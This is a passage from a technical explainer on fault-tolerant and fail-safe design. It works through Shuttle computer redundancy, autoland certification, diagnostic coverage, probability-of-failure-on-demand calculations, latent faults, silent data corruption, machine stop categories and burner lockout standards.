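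With four computers and one faulty relay unit, the Shuttle had the minimum number of units required by the 3f + 1 rule. But the units must also exchange their inputs and agree on them before calculating. The comparison Sklaroff describes covers only the computers' outputs, so it can detect a disagreement, but if the cause is a bad input, it can wrongly identify a healthy computer as faulty.

### The time available

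A correct response is no use if it comes too late. The time budget for a fault is

detection time + reaction time < time from fault to hazard

Detection time runs from the fault until something recognises it. Reaction time runs from then until the system has contained the danger.

For example, suppose a car is driving parallel to its lane markings, 0.6 metres from the marking on one side, when a steering fault accelerates it towards that marking at a constant 2 m/s². It drifts ½ × 2 × t² = t² metres in t seconds, so it reaches the marking after √0.6, or about 0.77, seconds.

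Stopping the faulty torque at that point would be too late, because the car is already moving sideways at about 1.5 m/s. If the remaining steering can accelerate the car at 2 m/s² in the other direction, the car drifts as far while slowing down as it did while speeding up. The correction must therefore begin before the car has drifted 0.3 metres, which happens about 0.55 seconds after the fault.

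A comparator that checks every 20 milliseconds and acts after three mismatches in a row needs at most 60 milliseconds to detect the fault. If switching to a second motor takes another 100 milliseconds, the car drifts less than 3 centimetres before the correction begins. A driver who takes a second to respond would start correcting after the car had drifted a metre. A switchover as slow as Skylab's could let the car drift more than 7 metres.

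Requiring several mismatches in a row reduces false alarms from brief disturbances, but it uses up some of the time available to respond to a fault. Delays after detection matter just as much. *Airworthiness Approval of Airborne Systems used for Takeoff, Precision Approach, Landing*, guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, includes sample flight-manual text on an autopilot that suddenly commands a control surface to its limit. During an approach, the aircraft loses 23 feet of altitude if the pilot begins to recover one second after recognising the problem, and a negligible amount if the pilot acts at once.

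Such a command could break up the Shuttle within 10 to 400 milliseconds, depending on the phase of flight, according to NASA. Crews of earlier spacecraft could switch to a standby unit by hand, as NASA notes in its history of the design, but no human could react quickly enough on the Shuttle.

The designers met the limit by having the actuators vote. Each of the four computers sent its command to a separate hydraulic channel, and the channels pushed against one another. If one computer commanded full deflection, the other three channels overpowered it immediately. As Sklaroff points out, the computers therefore did not need to identify the faulty one at once. They still had to identify it eventually, because an undetected faulty channel would leave the system less able to survive the next fault.

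### Automatic landing

An aircraft's autopilot can land in fog when the pilots see little or nothing of the runway. The FAA approves such landings partly based on what the system does after a failure. Its *Criteria for Approval/Authorization of All Weather Operations (AWO)* (2018) defines a fail-passive system as one whose failure causes no significant deviation in the aircraft's flight path or attitude, though the system may no longer be able to land the aircraft. A fail-operational system can complete the approach and touchdown after any single component fails.

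Under this definition of "fail-passive", the aircraft must be in trim when the autopilot disengages, so that it keeps flying steadily until the pilot takes over. The pilot must still take over, and usually responds with a go-around, abandoning the landing and climbing away.

With a fail-passive system, the crew uses a decision height, typically no lower than 50 feet. By that height, a pilot must be able to see enough to confirm that the aircraft will touch down in the right part of the runway. With a fail-operational system, the crew normally uses an alert height instead, at or below 200 feet. The crew goes around if a redundant part fails above the alert height, but the remaining equipment can complete the landing if the failure happens below it.

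A fail-passive landing system also requires better visibility, with a visual range of at least 600 feet at the touchdown zone. The minimum is 300 feet if the systems for landing and for steering along the runway afterwards are both fail-operational. Pilots need those 300 feet mainly for the slow last part of the run and for taxiing, since they do not need to see anything for the touchdown itself.

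The FAA's typical fail-operational layouts match two of the arrangements described above. One has two fail-passive autopilots, each with two channels, so one autopilot remains if the other fails. Another has three autopilots, so two remain after a failure and continue to check each other.

A crew may have to abandon a landing at 300 feet because of a failure that the same aircraft could survive at 100 feet, since a second failure could follow. The FAA requires the total loss of a fail-operational landing system below 200 feet to be "extremely remote", at most 1 in 10 million per landing, even if the pilots receive a warning. Without a warning, the limit is 1 in a billion.

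Suppose an aircraft has two independent autopilots, each failing once in 10,000 hours on average, and takes 17 seconds to descend the last 200 feet. The chance that a given autopilot fails in that time is about 4.7 × 10⁻⁷. The chance that both fail is about 2 × 10⁻¹³, far below either limit. But if one has already failed at 300 feet, the chance that the other fails during the final descent is 4.7 × 10⁻⁷, which exceeds even the looser limit. The system would then be fail-passive for the last 200 feet, although it would still be listed as fail-operational.

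### The Space Shuttle computers

NASA required the Shuttle's electronics to be "fail operational/fail safe". That meant the vehicle still had to be able to complete its full mission after any single failure and return safely to a runway after any two.

Both halves of the requirement came from the mission. NASA had long required a crew to abort unless it had at least two safe ways to return to Earth. Earlier capsules could meet this rule with a crude backup because they only had to parachute down near the recovery ships. The Shuttle had to glide to a precise landing, which demanded as much of its computers as any other part of the flight, so it needed a backup with full performance. NASA also considered it unacceptable for a programme with paying users to abort a mission after every single failure.

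Identifying a faulty unit by comparison requires three units. The designers used four so that three would remain to identify a second faulty unit after the first was removed.

Sklaroff describes how the computers identified which of them was faulty. In each cycle, every computer added up its critical commands and sent the total to the others. A computer voted against any other whose total differed from its own twice in a row. Votes from two different computers triggered a warning on the crew's panel. The comparison used less than 0.2 percent of the processor's capacity. A faulty computer could also stop its own transmissions automatically, but only if the crew had enabled this.

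After the first failure, the three remaining computers could still outvote a faulty one, as the contractor United Space Alliance (2007) explains. After the second, the remaining two could detect a disagreement but needed self-tests to find its source. The self-tests that Sklaroff considered practical to run in flight covered 88.7 percent of the central processor's critical hardware. The requirement did not cover a third failure, but a successful self-test could still leave one computer in control.

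Many computer failures are temporary upsets that a restart can clear. Sklaroff calculated that if these are twice as common as permanent failures, never restoring failed computers makes the loss of the whole set 16 times as likely as restoring them continually does. Restoring them only during quiet periods in orbit makes it 1.6 times as likely. The designers chose this option because it avoided adding a computer back into the set during a critical manoeuvre.

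The class again depends on the function. For the planned mission, the Shuttle was fail-operational after one failure and fail-safe after two. But the computers had to keep flying the vehicle through both failures, and so be fail-operational for that function, because the Shuttle could not reach its safe state, stationary on a runway, without them. NASA observes that the vehicle was too unstable during ascent or re-entry to fly by hand, even briefly, without computer assistance.

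In Sklaroff's account, a fifth identical computer handled non-critical work. By 2007 it ran a separate backup flight program. The four main computers all ran the same software, so an error in it could make them all send the same wrong command, and comparing their commands would not reveal the error.

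## What undetected faults do to redundant hardware

A spare unit helps only if the system detects that the first unit has failed. Calculations for redundant hardware often assume that it always does. With realistic monitoring, redundancy helps much less, and a poorly monitored pair can be less reliable than a single unit. According to the book chapter *Imperfect Fault Coverage*, reliability engineers have recognised the problem since 1969. A fault that the system fails to detect, isolate or recover from can spread and make the whole system fail, even when enough healthy units remain to run it.

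### Safe and dangerous, detected and undetected

IEC 61508 divides failures of safety equipment into safe and dangerous ones. For example, a gas pipeline may have a pressure sensor, a small computer and a valve that should close if the pressure rises too high. A safe failure closes the valve when nothing is wrong, or makes such a closure more likely. The textbook *Safety Instrumented Systems* describes these failures as nuisance trips, and notes that many people dislike calling them "safe". A dangerous failure can leave the equipment unable to close the valve when the pressure rises too high.

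A dangerous failure counts as detected if a built-in automatic diagnostic test finds it and raises an alarm. Bell, who chaired the working group on functional safety at the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), explains that a detected fault in a protection system reduces safety only slightly if someone repairs it within a reasonable time, often eight hours. This does not apply to continuous control systems such as a car's steering, where a fault can cause danger immediately.

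Diagnostic coverage (DC) is the share of dangerous failures that the automatic tests detect. Schneider Electric's *DC*, a glossary entry, uses it to split the rate of dangerous failures, λ_D, into two parts:

λ_DD = DC × λ_D (dangerous detected)

λ_DU = (1 − DC) × λ_D (dangerous undetected)

If the pipeline's protection fails dangerously ten times per million hours and its diagnostics detect 90 percent of those failures, one failure per million hours goes undetected.

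Technicians can still find such a failure with a proof test, a periodic check of whether the equipment can perform its safety function. On the pipeline, they might apply high pressure to the sensor and see whether the valve closes. The lecture notes *Concepts and Requirements*, which summarise a textbook chapter by Marvin Rausand, define dangerous undetected failures as those that proof tests reveal. But Iddir (2015), describing the definitions in IEC 61508-4, counts failures found by periodic tests as "detected". In the calculations below, "undetected" means that the automatic diagnostics miss the failure.

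The definitions may change soon. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), a draft of the third edition, adds definitions for diagnostic functions and artificial intelligence. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development*, a page from an industry group, gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. The second edition dates from 2010.

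### Where a coverage figure comes from

Diagnostic coverage depends on the type of fault. For example, many computers store an extra bit, called the parity bit, with each word of memory and set it so that the total number of 1s is even. The computer detects a single flipped bit because the total becomes odd, but it misses two flipped bits because the total stays even.

Now suppose one memory chip holds four bits of each word, and the chip breaks. It can corrupt those bits in 15 ways, of which 8 flip an odd number of bits and 7 flip an even number. If all 15 are equally likely, the parity check detects only 53 percent of the errors, although it detects every single-bit error. Designers can detect all 15 by storing four parity bits and assigning each of the chip's bits to a different one. Any error from that chip then changes at least one parity result.

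*Formal Analysis of SEU Mitigation for Early Dependability and Performability Analysis* (2017) defines coverage as the probability that the system detects a fault, given that the fault exists. Engineers can estimate it by fault injection, deliberately introducing faults and counting how many the system handles. If it handles 990 out of 1,000, they might claim 99 percent coverage.

That figure applies to the faults they injected. If the real equipment mostly suffers other faults, its coverage could be far lower. In *Fault Injection and Dependability Evaluation of Fault-Tolerant Systems*, Arlat, Costes and colleagues (1993) therefore combine the results of injection experiments with a model of how faults occur. The experiments can still include only the kinds of fault that someone has thought of.

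### A pair with imperfect coverage

Suppose two identical units run at the same time, and either can do the whole job. Each works throughout a mission with probability r, and the units fail independently. If one unit fails, let c be the probability that the system detects the failure, disconnects that unit and continues with the other. This is broader than diagnostic coverage, because the disconnection must also succeed.

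Both units work with probability r². Exactly one fails with probability 2r(1 − r), and the system survives a fraction c of those cases. Its reliability is therefore

R = r² + 2cr(1 − r)

With r = 0.99, a single unit has a 0.01 chance of failing. The pair compares as follows.

| Coverage c | Reliability of the pair | Chance of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9999 | 0.0001 |
| 0.9 | 0.9979 | 0.0021 |
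| 0.5 | 0.9900 | 0.0100 |
| 0 | 0.9801 | 0.0199 |

Lowering the coverage from 100 to 90 percent makes failure about 21 times as likely. At 90 percent coverage, about 95 percent of the system's failures come from a single fault that it mishandled while a healthy unit was still available.

At c = 0.5 the pair is exactly as reliable as one unit. Subtracting r from the formula shows that this is true for any r:

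R − r = r(1 − r)(2c − 1)

The first two factors are positive whenever r lies between 0 and 1, so the sign depends only on c. When c is below 0.5, the pair is worse than a single unit. A second unit roughly doubles the number of faults that can occur, so the system has to survive at least half of them to do as well as a single unit.

This result assumes that an unhandled fault in either unit can ruin the output. An idle standby unit can't do this while it is disconnected. Malaiya (2020), in *Fault Tolerant Computing*, gives the reliability of a primary unit with a backup as R₁ + C(1 − R₁)R₂, where C, the coverage, is the probability that the system detects the primary's failure and switches over successfully. In this model, adding the backup never makes the system less reliable than the primary alone. If both units have a reliability of 0.7, the system's reliability rises from 0.7 with no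 coverage to 0.91 with full coverage.

Adding more active units can make matters worse. If any one of n units can do the job, but a single unhandled fault stops the system, the reliability is

R = (r + c(1 − r))ⁿ − (c(1 − r))ⁿ

The first term is the probability that every unit either works or fails in a way the system handles. The second removes the case in which all of them fail. With r = 0.99 and c = 0.9, the probability of system failure is 0.0021 with two units and 0.0030 with three. Even with 99 percent coverage, adding the third unit does not improve reliability. *Achievable Limits on the Reliability of k-out-of-n:G Systems* (2008) reports the same pattern for systems that need k of their n units to work. When coverage is imperfect, adding units beyond an optimum number increases the probability of failure. A voter can avoid much of this problem because it outvotes a wrong unit without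 waiting for a self-test to find it.

Repair does not remove the problem either. Arnold (1973), at Bell Telephone Laboratories, studied duplicated systems that technicians repair after a fault. In theory such a system stops only after two faults, but generally some single faults can also stop it. Arnold showed that even a few such faults could severely shorten the average time to system failure.

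### Protection that waits for a demand

The pipeline's shut-off valve may go years without having to close. The useful measure for such equipment is its average probability of failure on demand (PFD), the chance that it is out of order at a random moment.

Let λ be the rate of dangerous undetected failures and T the time between proof tests. If the equipment works perfectly after each test, the probability that it has failed by time t is approximately λt, as long as this is small. It rises from zero just after one test to λT just before the next, so the average for one channel is

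PFD = λT/2

A channel is a sensor, computer and valve that can together perform the safety function on their own. If a channel has a failure rate λ of 10⁻⁶ per hour and is tested once a year (every 8,760 hours), its probability of failure on demand (PFD) is about 0.0044. If the pressure rises dangerously once every ten years, the protection will fail to respond about once in 2,300 years. The calculation ignores repair time, which is short compared with a year.

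An active safeguard may also have to keep working after it starts. *Concepts and Requirements* gives the example of a fire pump with a 2 percent chance of not starting. If the pump fails at a rate of 0.01 per hour while running and a fire takes three hours to put out, the chance of it failing during the fire adds about 3 percent. With one fire every 20 years, the pump fails to put out a fire about once every 400 years, and most of those failures happen after it has started. A proof test that only checks whether the pump starts gives little information about these later failures.

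IEC 61508 groups PFD values into safety integrity levels, or SILs. SIL 2 covers values from 0.001 up to 0.01, and SIL 3 covers values from 0.0001 up to 0.001. The single channel's PFD of 0.0044 is in the SIL 2 range.

A good calculated figure is not enough to claim a level, because the model and its data may be wrong. One route through the standard also uses the safe failure fraction, the share of all failures that are either safe or dangerous but detected. The requirements are stricter if engineers don't fully know how a component fails, how often it fails or how it behaves after a fault. For example, at a safe failure fraction of 85 percent, a complex "smart" sensor needs a redundant channel to qualify for SIL 2, while a simple, well-understood sensor does not need one.

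However, the safe failure fraction can be misleading. A component with 30 safe or detected failures and 10 dangerous undetected failures per billion hours has a fraction of 75 percent. If a redesign adds 60 nuisance trips per billion hours, which count as safe failures, the fraction rises to 90 percent, although the component fails dangerously just as often.

### When both channels fail together

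A second complete channel, with its own sensor, computer and valve, should make the pipeline much safer. If the channels fail independently, the probability that both have failed by time t is (λt)². Averaged over the test interval T, this probability is λ²T²/3, or about 0.000026.

Squaring the single-channel average gives λ²T²/4, which is too low. If technicians test both channels on the same day, both are most likely to be faulty at the same time, just before the next test. The 61508 Association's *Reliability* (2023) corrects for this effect.

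Real channels share causes of failure. The same batch of faulty valves might supply both, or the same technician might calibrate both sensors wrongly. Engineers represent this with β, the share of a channel's failures that disable both channels at once. For two channels tested together, the Association gives

PFD = ((1 − β)λT)²/3 + βλT/2

The first term covers independent failures and the second covers common-cause failures. With β = 0.1, the first is about 0.00002 and the second about 0.00044, for a total of about 0.00046. This total is in the SIL 3 range and nearly ten times lower than for one channel, but 18 times higher than for two independent channels. At β = 1, every failure disables both channels, so the second channel provides no benefit.

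Some calculations leave out common-cause failures. Microchip assumes independent channels and perfect proof tests in its safety model, but recommends different technologies and separate power supplies to make the independence realistic. Bell calls systematic and common-cause failures the limiting factor on safety integrity. He doubts that different software in each channel helps much, because most mistakes are in the specification that both programs follow.

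A third channel has only a limited effect on the common-cause term. In *Calculation of PFD using PDS method*, Lundteigen and Rausand multiply that term by 0.5 if any one of three channels can stop the hazard, and by 2 if two of the three must agree. On these figures, the term is twice as large with two-out-of-three voting as with a pair in which either channel is enough. Designers may still choose two-out-of-three voting because one faulty channel can't shut down the plant by itself.

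β describes hardware failures. For a systematic fault in a program that both channels run, the common share is effectively 1, whatever figure the engineers used for the valves.

### Proof tests that miss faults

The PFD formulas above also assume that a proof test finds every dangerous failure, but a typical valve test may miss some. The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024) analyses a test that includes a timed closure and a visual inspection, but no leak test. Internal leakage, where gas passes through the closed valve, accounts for 15 percent of the valve's failures in the data used, so the test has a coverage of 85 percent. A valve with this fault could pass the test every year.

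Failures that the test misses remain until someone replaces or fully overhauls the equipment. If P is the proof-test coverage and T₂ the time between overhauls, the PFD of one channel becomes

PFD = PλT/2 + (1 − P)λT₂/2

For the pipeline channel, 85 percent coverage and an overhaul every ten years give an average probability of failure on demand of 0.0037 + 0.0066, or about 0.0103. The 15 percent of failures that the test cannot detect contribute more than the 85 percent it can, because they can persist ten times as long. This lowers the channel from SIL 2 to SIL 1, even though its parts are no less reliable.

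The Association gives a larger example with three pressure sensors, redundant computer modules and two valves. The system reduces the risk by a factor of 717 if proof tests find every fault, but only by a factor of 295 if they find 90 percent of faults in the sensors, 98 percent in the computer modules and 85 percent in the valves. The valves account for about 80 percent of the remaining probability of failure, so better computer diagnostics would hardly help.

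Testing the two pipeline channels six months apart also halves the average time a common-cause failure persists, provided technicians test the other channel immediately whenever they find a fault in one. Each channel still gets one scheduled test a year, but the PFD of the pair with β = 0.1 falls from about 0.00046 to about 0.00023.

### Latent faults

Redundancy can hide faults as well as tolerate them. Many gas burners have two shut-off valves in series, either of which can stop the gas. If one sticks open, the other still shuts off the gas every time, so the burner runs normally and its owner doesn't notice the fault.

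The stuck valve is a latent fault, which has no effect by itself but leaves the system unprotected against a second fault. The designer may have correctly claimed that the burner is fail-safe for a fault in either valve, but after the first valve sticks, the burner depends entirely on the second.

The parts that check for faults can have latent faults too. If the comparator in a compared pair gets stuck reporting "equal", the fault has no effect while both computers agree, but when one later sends a wrong command, the comparator lets it through. Testing only the two computers will not reveal this fault, so a test also has to feed the comparator two different values and check that it disconnects the output.

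A start-up test can shorten the time a latent fault stays hidden. Before lighting the flame, a burner's controller can close both valves, fill or empty the pipe between them, and measure the pressure there. An unexpected rise or fall indicates a leaking valve, and the controller does not light the burner.

If each valve sticks open at a rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour and a technician tests it once a year, the average chance that a given valve is stuck is about 0.0044. If the controller tests it at every start, and starts are six hours apart, the chance is about 0.000003. The valves fail just as often, but there is much less time for a second fault to occur before the first is found.

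A car can similarly test a backup steering motor before each trip. A chemical plant that runs for years gets few start-up tests, and Bell notes that proof tests typically take place during plant shutdowns. Between shutdowns, the plant must rely on tests that do not interrupt production. Such a test may move a valve slightly without closing it, which shows that the valve is not stuck but does not show that it can stop the flow.

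A test also shows only that the equipment worked under the test conditions. A cold motor with no load may pass at start-up and then fail on a long bend once it is hot. A latent fault can also appear a minute after the test and remain hidden until the next one.

### Processors that compute wrong answers

Some processors have faults that even thorough tests can miss. These processors keep running and report no error, but occasionally produce a wrong result. Engineers call this silent data corruption.

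Two reports in 2021 brought the problem to wide attention. *Cores that don't count*, by Hochschild and colleagues at Google, reported a few faulty processor cores per several thousand machines. The errors often affected only certain operations and could depend on temperature, voltage or the data. *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale*, by Dixit and colleagues at Facebook (now Meta), described a core that calculated the whole-number part of 1.1⁵³ as 0 instead of 156. A program used this kind of calculation to work out file sizes, so it treated some files as empty and lost their contents.

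Later measurements suggest that such defects are uncommon but frequent enough to matter in a large fleet. *Understanding Silent Data Corruptions in a Large Production CPU Population* (2023) found them in about 3.6 of every 10,000 processors in Alibaba's data centres. *How Meta keeps its AI hardware reliable* (2025) reports them in roughly one device in a thousand. These figures are shares of devices with a defect, so they can't be used as hourly failure rates in the formulas above. They also come from data centres, and processors built for cars or aircraft may behave differently.

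A watchdog does not detect this kind of fault, and a self-test detects it only if it happens to run the affected operation with the data and conditions that trigger the fault. Comparing the outputs of two processors that run the same calculation is more effective, because if one is defective, the other is unlikely to produce the same wrong answer. If they run a driving policy, the comparison can reveal an arithmetic error in one processor, but not a wrong steering angle that comes from the policy itself.

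## What the rules require of a safe stop and a lockout

Standards for machines and burners specify how the equipment must stop when a fault is detected, what keeps it stopped and who may start it again. These rules matter because a heavy saw blade can coast for a minute after its motor loses power, and a conveyor can start again while someone is clearing a jam.

### Three ways to stop a machine

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories. They differ in when the machine's actuators, such as its motors, lose power.

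| Stop category | What happens | Actuator power afterwards | Allowed for an emergency stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power goes off at once, and the machine coasts or brakes mechanically to rest | Off | Yes |
| 1 | The machine comes to rest under control, then power goes off | Off | Yes |
| 2 | The machine comes to rest under control, and power stays on | On | No |

Suppose a loaded conveyor moves at 2 m/s and friction alone slows it at 0.5 m/s². After a category 0 stop, it keeps moving for 4 seconds and travels 4 metres. If its motor can brake it at 2 m/s², a category 1 stop takes 1 second and the conveyor travels 1 metre.

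The shorter stop depends on a working motor and drive (the electronics that control the motor). Designers commonly add a timer that cuts the power after a fixed delay, in case the drive fails to brake. With a delay of 1.5 seconds, a drive that does not respond to the stop command moves the belt another 3 metres at full speed, and the belt then coasts for 4 more. This total of 7 metres is longer than a category 0 stop, so the better choice depends partly on whether the drive might be faulty.

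Category 2 suits a robot arm that must hold its position between tasks. It is unsuitable for an emergency stop because the motors still have power, so a fault in the control electronics could move the arm while someone is freeing a trapped hand. As fault responses, category 0 is fail-passive, category 1 uses power to reach the safe state but not to stay there, and category 2 relies on continued power, as fail-active responses do.

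ISO's *Safety of machinery* (ISO 13850, 2015) gives the rules for emergency stops. A single human action must trigger the stop, which overrides all other functions in every operating mode. The stop must not impair other protective functions, such as fire suppression or the release of trapped people. It also must not create new hazards, so some equipment may have to stay powered. A magnetic chuck, for example, needs current to hold a spinning workpiece.

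ISO also requires that people be able to press the emergency stop button without first considering the consequences. The designer must therefore find a way of stopping that is acceptable whatever the machine is doing. The standard exempts machines on which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk. It also forbids designers to use an emergency stop as a substitute for guards and other safeguards.

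### Holding the stop until someone resets it

An emergency stop must hold until a person deliberately resets it, and until then no start command may affect the stopped operations. The usual red button latches when someone presses it, and an operator resets it by twisting it or pulling it out. The reset must not start the machine. It only allows a separate start command to work again.

ISO 13849-1, the standard for safety-related parts of machine control systems, has similar rules for resets after other protective stops. For example, a light curtain may stop a robot when a worker walks through the beam. The worker can then stand inside the robot's enclosure without blocking the beam, so a clear beam does not show that the enclosure is empty.

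Under the 2015 edition, the reset needs its own manually operated device, placed outside the danger zone with a good view of it. The reset works only if all the safety functions and safeguards are working, and it must not itself start any motion. The control system accepts the reset only when the operator releases the button, so a button that is jammed or taped down cannot keep resetting the machine.

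### A burner from start signal to lockout

Unlike most machines, burner controls may restart several times without human help. Two of the standards that cover them are the European standard EN 298, published by CEN as *Automatic burner control systems for burners and appliances* (2022), and the fifth edition of IEC 60730-2-5, published by IEC as *Automatic electrical controls* (2026).

In a gas boiler with a fan, the sequence begins with the valves and the igniter unpowered. The thermostat sends a start signal, and the fan blows air through the chamber to clear any leftover gas. The control then switches on the igniter, opens the gas valve and waits for a flame signal. If none arrives within a set "safety time", it closes the valve. If the flame lights, the burner enters its running position and the control keeps monitoring the flame.

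The start-up sequence can also test the flame detector, because there should be no flame before the valve opens. Fireye's *BurnerPRO UV FR Flame Amplifers* (2023), a manufacturer's document, describes a control that locks out, with its fuel valves unpowered, if it detects a flame before the start or while the fan is clearing the chamber. This check would catch a memory cell stuck at "flame present", but only at the next start. If the cell sticks and the flame then goes out during the same run, the check comes too late.

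When the flame goes out, the detector's signal falls. IEC defines one signal level for recognising a new flame and a lower one for recognising its loss. This prevents the reading from switching rapidly between "present" and "absent" when the signal is weak and flickering.

When the flame goes out, the control performs a safety shutdown by removing power from the valves and the igniter, unless it is allowed to relight the burner at once. CEN uses the term "flame failure response time" for the interval between the loss of the flame and the removal of power from the valves.

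What happens next depends on the appliance. IEC leaves specific times and sequences to the standards for each type of equipment, and these determine which of the following responses the control may use:

- In a relight, the control switches the igniter back on while the gas continues to flow.
- In a recycle, it shuts off the gas and then repeats the whole start-up sequence automatically.
- In a lockout, it keeps the gas off until a reset.

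Some controls lock out after one failed ignition, while others allow up to three repetitions. Each failed attempt lets unburnt gas into the chamber. A 24-kilowatt boiler uses about two-thirds of a litre of natural gas per second, so with a safety time of 5 seconds, one failed ignition releases about 3.3 litres and three release about 10. CEN defines an "inter-purge time" for clearing the chamber between attempts, and IEC defines a period equal to the total time the valves are open before lockout.

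Restarting makes sense if the cause was temporary, such as a gust of wind down the flue. It does not fix a broken igniter, so a control that repeatedly fails to light the burner must eventually stop trying to restart it.

### Volatile and non-volatile lockout

Both standards define two types of lockout. Only a manual reset clears a non-volatile lockout, while a volatile lockout also clears when the power supply is interrupted and then returns. These definitions have hardly changed since the third edition of the IEC standard in 2000. IEC's *Automatic electrical controls for household and similar use* (2009) reproduces that edition with its amendments.

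A volatile lockout offers weaker protection because a brief power cut can clear it in an empty building, and the control may then try to light a burner that nobody has inspected. CEN warns that a thermostat's switching can also reset the lockout. If the thermostat interrupts the control's power supply, the burner could start a new series of ignition attempts every time the room gets cold.

A control with non-volatile lockout needs something that keeps its state without power, such as a mechanical latch or permanent memory. Electrical disturbances must not release the lockout either. The *Standards Update Notice* (2023) from Intertek, a testing company, describes the tests in the 2022 North American version of the IEC standard. Testers apply voltage surges to the control during start-up, normal running and lockout. At the lower test level, no lockout may reset. At the next level, a control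 may restart from volatile lockout but not from non-volatile lockout.

The standards are less strict about where the reset comes from. *Basic Documentation LME7*, the manual for one burner control, instructs the user to press a button for about one second. This works only if the supply voltage is high enough and all the contacts in the line are closed. But according to IEC, various electronic devices, including mobile ones, can perform the reset, so the person doing it may not be near the burner. Intertek reports that in the North American version, a timer or other automatic device may reset a lockout if the standard for the particular application accepts it.

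### Faults inside the burner control

A flame can go out while the control itself is working perfectly. The standards also specify what the control must do when one of its own parts fails. CEN requires burner controls to be fail-safe and gives the word a meaning that a laboratory can test. An annex lists the ways in which electrical and electronic components can fail, and assessors examine the effect of each fault. For any first fault, together with any faults that it causes, CEN accepts these outcomes:

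- The control stops working, with no power to any fuel valve.
- The control performs a safety shutdown within 3 seconds or goes into lockout. If someone resets the lockout while the fault is still present, the control must lock out again.
- The control keeps running but identifies the fault during its next start-up, and then stops.
- The control continues to meet all the standard's other functional requirements.

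The 24-kilowatt boiler would release about 2 litres of gas in 3 seconds if its flame were out, and about 2,400 litres if the valve stayed open for an hour.

A control may wait until the next start-up to identify a fault only if its design limits each run to less than 24 hours. Otherwise, a burner that runs for months could run with a latent fault all that time. A control that still meets every requirement despite a fault is fail-operational for that fault under the taxonomy of Stolte and colleagues, but CEN counts it as "fail-safe".

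For a second, independent fault, CEN refers to a companion standard, EN 13611. Broadly, if the control has tolerated one fault, a second must still not leave the burner running unsafely. Testers may introduce the second fault at any time. If the result is unacceptable and less than 24 hours have passed since the first fault, they repeat the test with the faults 24 hours apart. A control can therefore pass by detecting the first fault within 24 hours and shutting down.

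The 24-hour rule treats two independent faults on the same day as too unlikely to design for. A component with a failure rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour has about a 0.000024 chance of failing on a given day. The rule would be much harder to justify if a single event, such as a lightning strike, could cause both faults.

Parts can also fail while the burner is locked out. The assessment of these faults is meant to ensure that they do not put the burner back into unsafe operation unnoticed. If the control had no fault when it locked out, for example because it locked out when the flame went out, CEN assumes that no internal fault occurs in the first 24 hours.

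A lockout has no effect if the switch that supplies a valve has welded shut, so burner controls generally need at least two switching elements that can cut the power. In the North American version, two contacts operated by one relay count as a single element, because the relay could stick and hold both closed. A short circuit outside the control could also weld two separate relays at once. One accepted defence is a permanently fitted fuse rated below 0.6 times the relay's current rating, which means a fuse below 3 amperes for a 5-ampere relay.

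CEN also permits one switching element for each of two valves if the system tests the valves for leaks in every burner cycle. This replaces some redundancy with more frequent detection.

"Fail-safe" in EN 298 therefore covers a stated set of faults, with stated exceptions. For example, the assessment excludes internal faults in the circuit that checks a certain type of flame sensor, if the burner starts at least once a day. Neither compliance with EN 298 nor a safety integrity level (SIL) rating establishes the other by itself. The EN 298 assessment examines what each listed fault does, while a SIL assessment also considers how often dangerous failures occur.

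### Energy isolation during maintenance

In factories, "lockout" often means a procedure that protects people who repair or service machines, as in the US workplace safety regulation OSHA 1910.147. We call this procedure "energy isolation" here to avoid confusion with the lockout of a burner control.

To lock out a machine, a worker shuts it down, cuts off its energy source with a device such as a disconnect switch or valve, and attaches a personal padlock. The worker then makes any stored energy safe, for example by lowering a raised load or releasing trapped pressure, and checks that the isolation has worked. Normally only the person who attached the padlock may remove it.

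A push button does not count as an isolating device under the regulation, because it only sends a signal to the control circuit. ISO notes that an emergency stop does not count as a measure against unexpected start-up. Both depend on the control system continuing to act on a stored command, and that system may be the part under repair.

A burner in non-volatile lockout still has gas at its valve and power to its control. If a technician closes and locks a manual valve upstream, and that valve holds, no signal from the control can bring gas to the burner. The technician therefore does not need to know how the control might fail.

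### Running on with a known fault

Stopping a machine at every detected fault can be expensive, particularly if other machines depend on it. Operators who repeatedly lose production this way may be tempted to bypass the safety equipment. *Fault tolerance in machine safety* (2019), a white paper from the German electrical manufacturers' association ZVEI, therefore describes when a machine might keep running for a limited time with a fault in a safety function.

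The proposal covers machines with two channels that can each perform the safety function. If one fails, the other can still stop the machine. ZVEI calls running on the remaining channel "degraded operation", though that channel may stop the machine just as quickly as before. If it does, the safety function is fail-operational for the first fault but has less protection against a second.

A component called the decision-maker evaluates each detected fault and chooses between an immediate stop and continued operation. It must meet at least the same safety level as the safety function. Operation may continue only after a random component failure that does not immediately endanger the safety function. Systematic and common-cause failures always require a stop, because they may affect the remaining channel too.

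ZVEI considers it possible for a machine using the systems available in 2019 to keep running for up to one week after a fault, although the machine builder may have to set a shorter period. The machine must alert its operators to the fault, and it must stop when the period ends or a second fault occurs. It may not begin another such period until someone has repaired the fault.

If the remaining channel fails dangerously at a rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour, its chance of failing is about 0.00017 within a week (168 hours) and about 0.0007 within a month. ZVEI warns against using such calculations to postpone the repair, because whatever damaged the first channel may soon damage the second. The calculation covers only random failures, so whoever postpones the repair has to be very sure that the first failure was random.

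Operation can continue without a time limit if other measures make up for the lost protection, such as limiting dangerous movements to very low speed. Most of the white paper's editorial group worked for manufacturers, though it also included staff from accident insurance institutions. ZVEI acknowledged that no standard described degraded operation at the time, so the paper is a proposal rather than a rule.

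ZVEI also describes a case in which protection weakens although no part of the safety function has failed. A driverless factory vehicle detects a person ahead and brakes, but a burst pipe has made the floor wet. Suppose the vehicle travels at 1.5 metres per second and its detector has a range of 1.5 metres. On a dry floor it brakes at 2 m/s² and stops in about 0.6 metres. If the wet floor allows only 0.5 m/s², it needs 2.25 metres and hits the person. Diagnostics that look for broken components would find no fault in either channel. ZVEI calls this "indirect degradation" but does not develop rules for it.

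### European law on machines and AI

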